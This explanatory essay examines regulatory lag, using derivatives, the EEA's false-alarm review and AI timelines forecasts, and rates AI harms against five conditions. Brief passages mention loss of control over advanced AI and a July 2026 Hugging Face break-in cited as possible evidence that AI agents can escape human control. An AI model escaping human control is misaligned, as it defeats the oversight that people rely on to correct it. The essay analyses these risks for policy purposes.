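A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who led the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether derivatives that banks traded privately needed new rules. Other senior officials objected, and Congress temporarily barred the commission from acting. That September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed because of losses on derivatives and other bets, and 14 financial firms rescued it.

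Congress nevertheless exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation when it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000. Their total face value grew from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008, although face value greatly overstates the money at risk. In September 2008 the government had to rescue the insurer AIG, which had promised to cover losses on mortgage investments without setting aside enough money to pay. The government eventually committed about $182 billion, which it later recovered with a profit.

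In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required traders to put many derivatives through clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller and collects money from both in case one fails. Compulsory clearing began in March 2013, but other parts of the act took much longer. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021 and cost banks more than $10 billion, a rule requiring firms to report the kind of derivative it used was still eight months from taking effect. Congress also repealed part of the act in 2014, after banks lobbied against it.

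Nobody can say what share of later harm these rules prevented, because financial crises are rare and have many causes. A late financial rule may work well, but a government can show this only by getting through the next crisis. It is just as hard to say how much of the permanent harm the 2000 law caused. Millions of people lost their jobs in the crisis, and the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the law a key turning point on the way to it. But four of the ten commissioners dissented and gave more weight to other causes, such as the credit bubble and housing policy.

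### How common are false alarms?

These cases are mostly about warnings that proved right. The European Environment Agency has made the fullest attempt to learn from such cases, in two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, from 2001, had 14 case studies. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked contributors when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did. The second, from 2013, added cases such as leaded petrol and mercury poisoning in Japan. The lessons include monitoring health and the environment over the long term, keeping regulators independent of interested parties, and acting when there are reasonable grounds for concern instead of waiting for more analysis.

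Like the historical examples in the California report on frontier AI, these cases were not a random sample. The agency's editors chose topics with the help of advisers and usually asked people who had already studied a hazard closely to write about it.

The second volume also includes Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation or unfounded scares. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

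| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, slow approval of food irradiation, a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and a mass vaccination against swine flu. In 1976 the US government planned to vaccinate everyone in the country against a flu strain that had infected soldiers at one army base. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over a link to a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came.

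Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precaution. Their figures support only the weaker conclusion that critics often call something a false alarm too soon. The 88 cases came from critics' lists, not from a sample of all precautionary rules, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which such rules prove mistaken. The early guidelines on recombinant DNA, for example, are not among the 88.

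The result also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Four of the 32 cases with a clear verdict on the risk, or one in eight, were false alarms. If all the unsettled cases were also false alarms, the total would be 36 out of 64, more than half. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the criteria in an earlier version of the review could label even a nonexistent risk as real, for instance by treating a cautious regulatory assumption as a measured fact. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they published the full list so that others could check it.

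Benefits lost to caution are also harder to count than injuries. A child with lead poisoning appears in health statistics, but nobody can identify the patient who would have survived with a medicine that a company decided not to develop. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that regulators acting in the name of precaution have caused deaths in this way. Hansen and Tickner do consider some lost benefits, citing an American estimate that the benefits of food irradiation would be more than twice its costs. On nuclear power, however, they discuss its expense and waste but do not weigh them against the deaths from coal.

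### When late rules work

Five conditions explain much of the difference between the four cases: whether people can see the harm, whether they can trace it to a clear cause, whether only a few producers have to change, whether a substitute is available, and whether most of the damage is reversible.

Car crashes were easy to see, and the few manufacturers could add seat belts and keep selling cars. CFCs also had few producers. One American company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply, and it supported limits once it expected to sell substitutes. Leaded petrol had few producers and a substitute from the start, but its harm was hard to see and the industry controlled most of the research. Derivatives met fewer of the conditions. Their danger was hidden in private contracts until firms began to fail, and economists still disagree about how much of the 2008 financial crisis they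 caused.

Four cases cannot prove a general rule, and anyone can fit conditions to outcomes already known. Climate change is a useful check because it was not one of the four. It has a clear cause, but billions of people burn fossil fuels, substitutes were expensive for a long time, and much of the damage is permanent. Rules have been slow to catch up, as the five conditions would predict.

AI meets the conditions for some harms but not others. The ratings below are rough judgements.

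| AI harm | Visible? | Clear cause? | Few producers? | Substitute? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake intimate images | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Biased hiring software | Only across many cases | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Cyberattacks using models on a company's servers | Usually | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Misuse of a dangerous open-weight model | Partly | Partly | Only before release | Yes | No |
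| Loss of control over an advanced AI system | Only in early incidents | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Perhaps not |

Late rules are most likely to work against fake images, because the harm is obvious and the remedy is narrow. Biased hiring, like the harm from leaded petrol, is harder to detect. A rejected applicant cannot see the pattern, so someone independent has to collect the data. A late rule can still stop the bias, and a court can compensate some of the victims.

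Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few producers, which makes it easier to regulate late. In June 2026 the US government needed to deal with only one company to take two models out of use. That advantage disappears once a developer releases a model's weights. Late rules are least suited to loss of control, because if an AI system did permanent damage on a large scale, a later rule could prevent further damage and still have failed.

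### How long is ten years in AI?

The shortest lag among the four cases was about 12 years, though the American ban on CFC spray cans took only four years. If the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts as credible evidence that AI agents can escape human control, an enforced rule that followed ten years later would arrive in July 2036. Whether that is late depends on how fast AI develops, and forecasters disagree widely about that.

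In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. On this forecast, the rule would come about nine years too late to govern that step. They also cite an estimate that one leading company, Anthropic, is already making progress about twice as fast as it used to. At that pace, a ten-year lag would allow as much progress as about 20 years at the old rate.

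Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. A rule that took ten years would then arrive about four years early, in 2036, but one with a 15-year lag, like the rules for ozone and derivatives, would arrive a year late, in 2041. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, in which case even the ten-year rule would be at least seven years late.

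The two forecasts concern different milestones, and neither predicts when harm will occur. A government that doesn't know which forecast is right still has a reason to shorten the lag, because a ten-year lag leaves enough time only if the milestone arrives around Erdil's median date or later. To have a rule in force by the end of 2027, the government would have to act within about 17 months of the break-in, and China put its chatbot rules in place in eight months.

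Some evidence suggests that law is moving faster for AI than it did for earlier technologies. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, the last chapter of the 2013 volume, stated that people were adopting technology faster while policymakers were acting more slowly. *Accountability in AI*, by Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021), found the opposite for AI policy and judged that it was moving from principles to regulation about twice as fast as data protection had. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued data protection principles in 1980, and the EU passed a directive in 1995 that applied from 1998. The OECD's AI principles came in 2019, and the European Commission proposed a law in April 2021. Percy and colleagues saw the faster pace partly as a danger, because hasty rules may be ineffective.

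Their comparison stops at a proposal, but the difference remains if one counts laws in force. The AI Act entered into force about five years after the OECD's principles, while the data protection directive took 15 years to pass. Even after the EU's postponement, the first delayed high-risk rules should apply less than nine years after the principles, compared with 18 years for data protection.

This comparison measures the time from principles to law, whereas regulatory lag runs from evidence of harm to enforcement. The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, nearly a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. But under the act's timetable, the Commission could not fine developers for violating those duties until August 2026, a month after the break-in.
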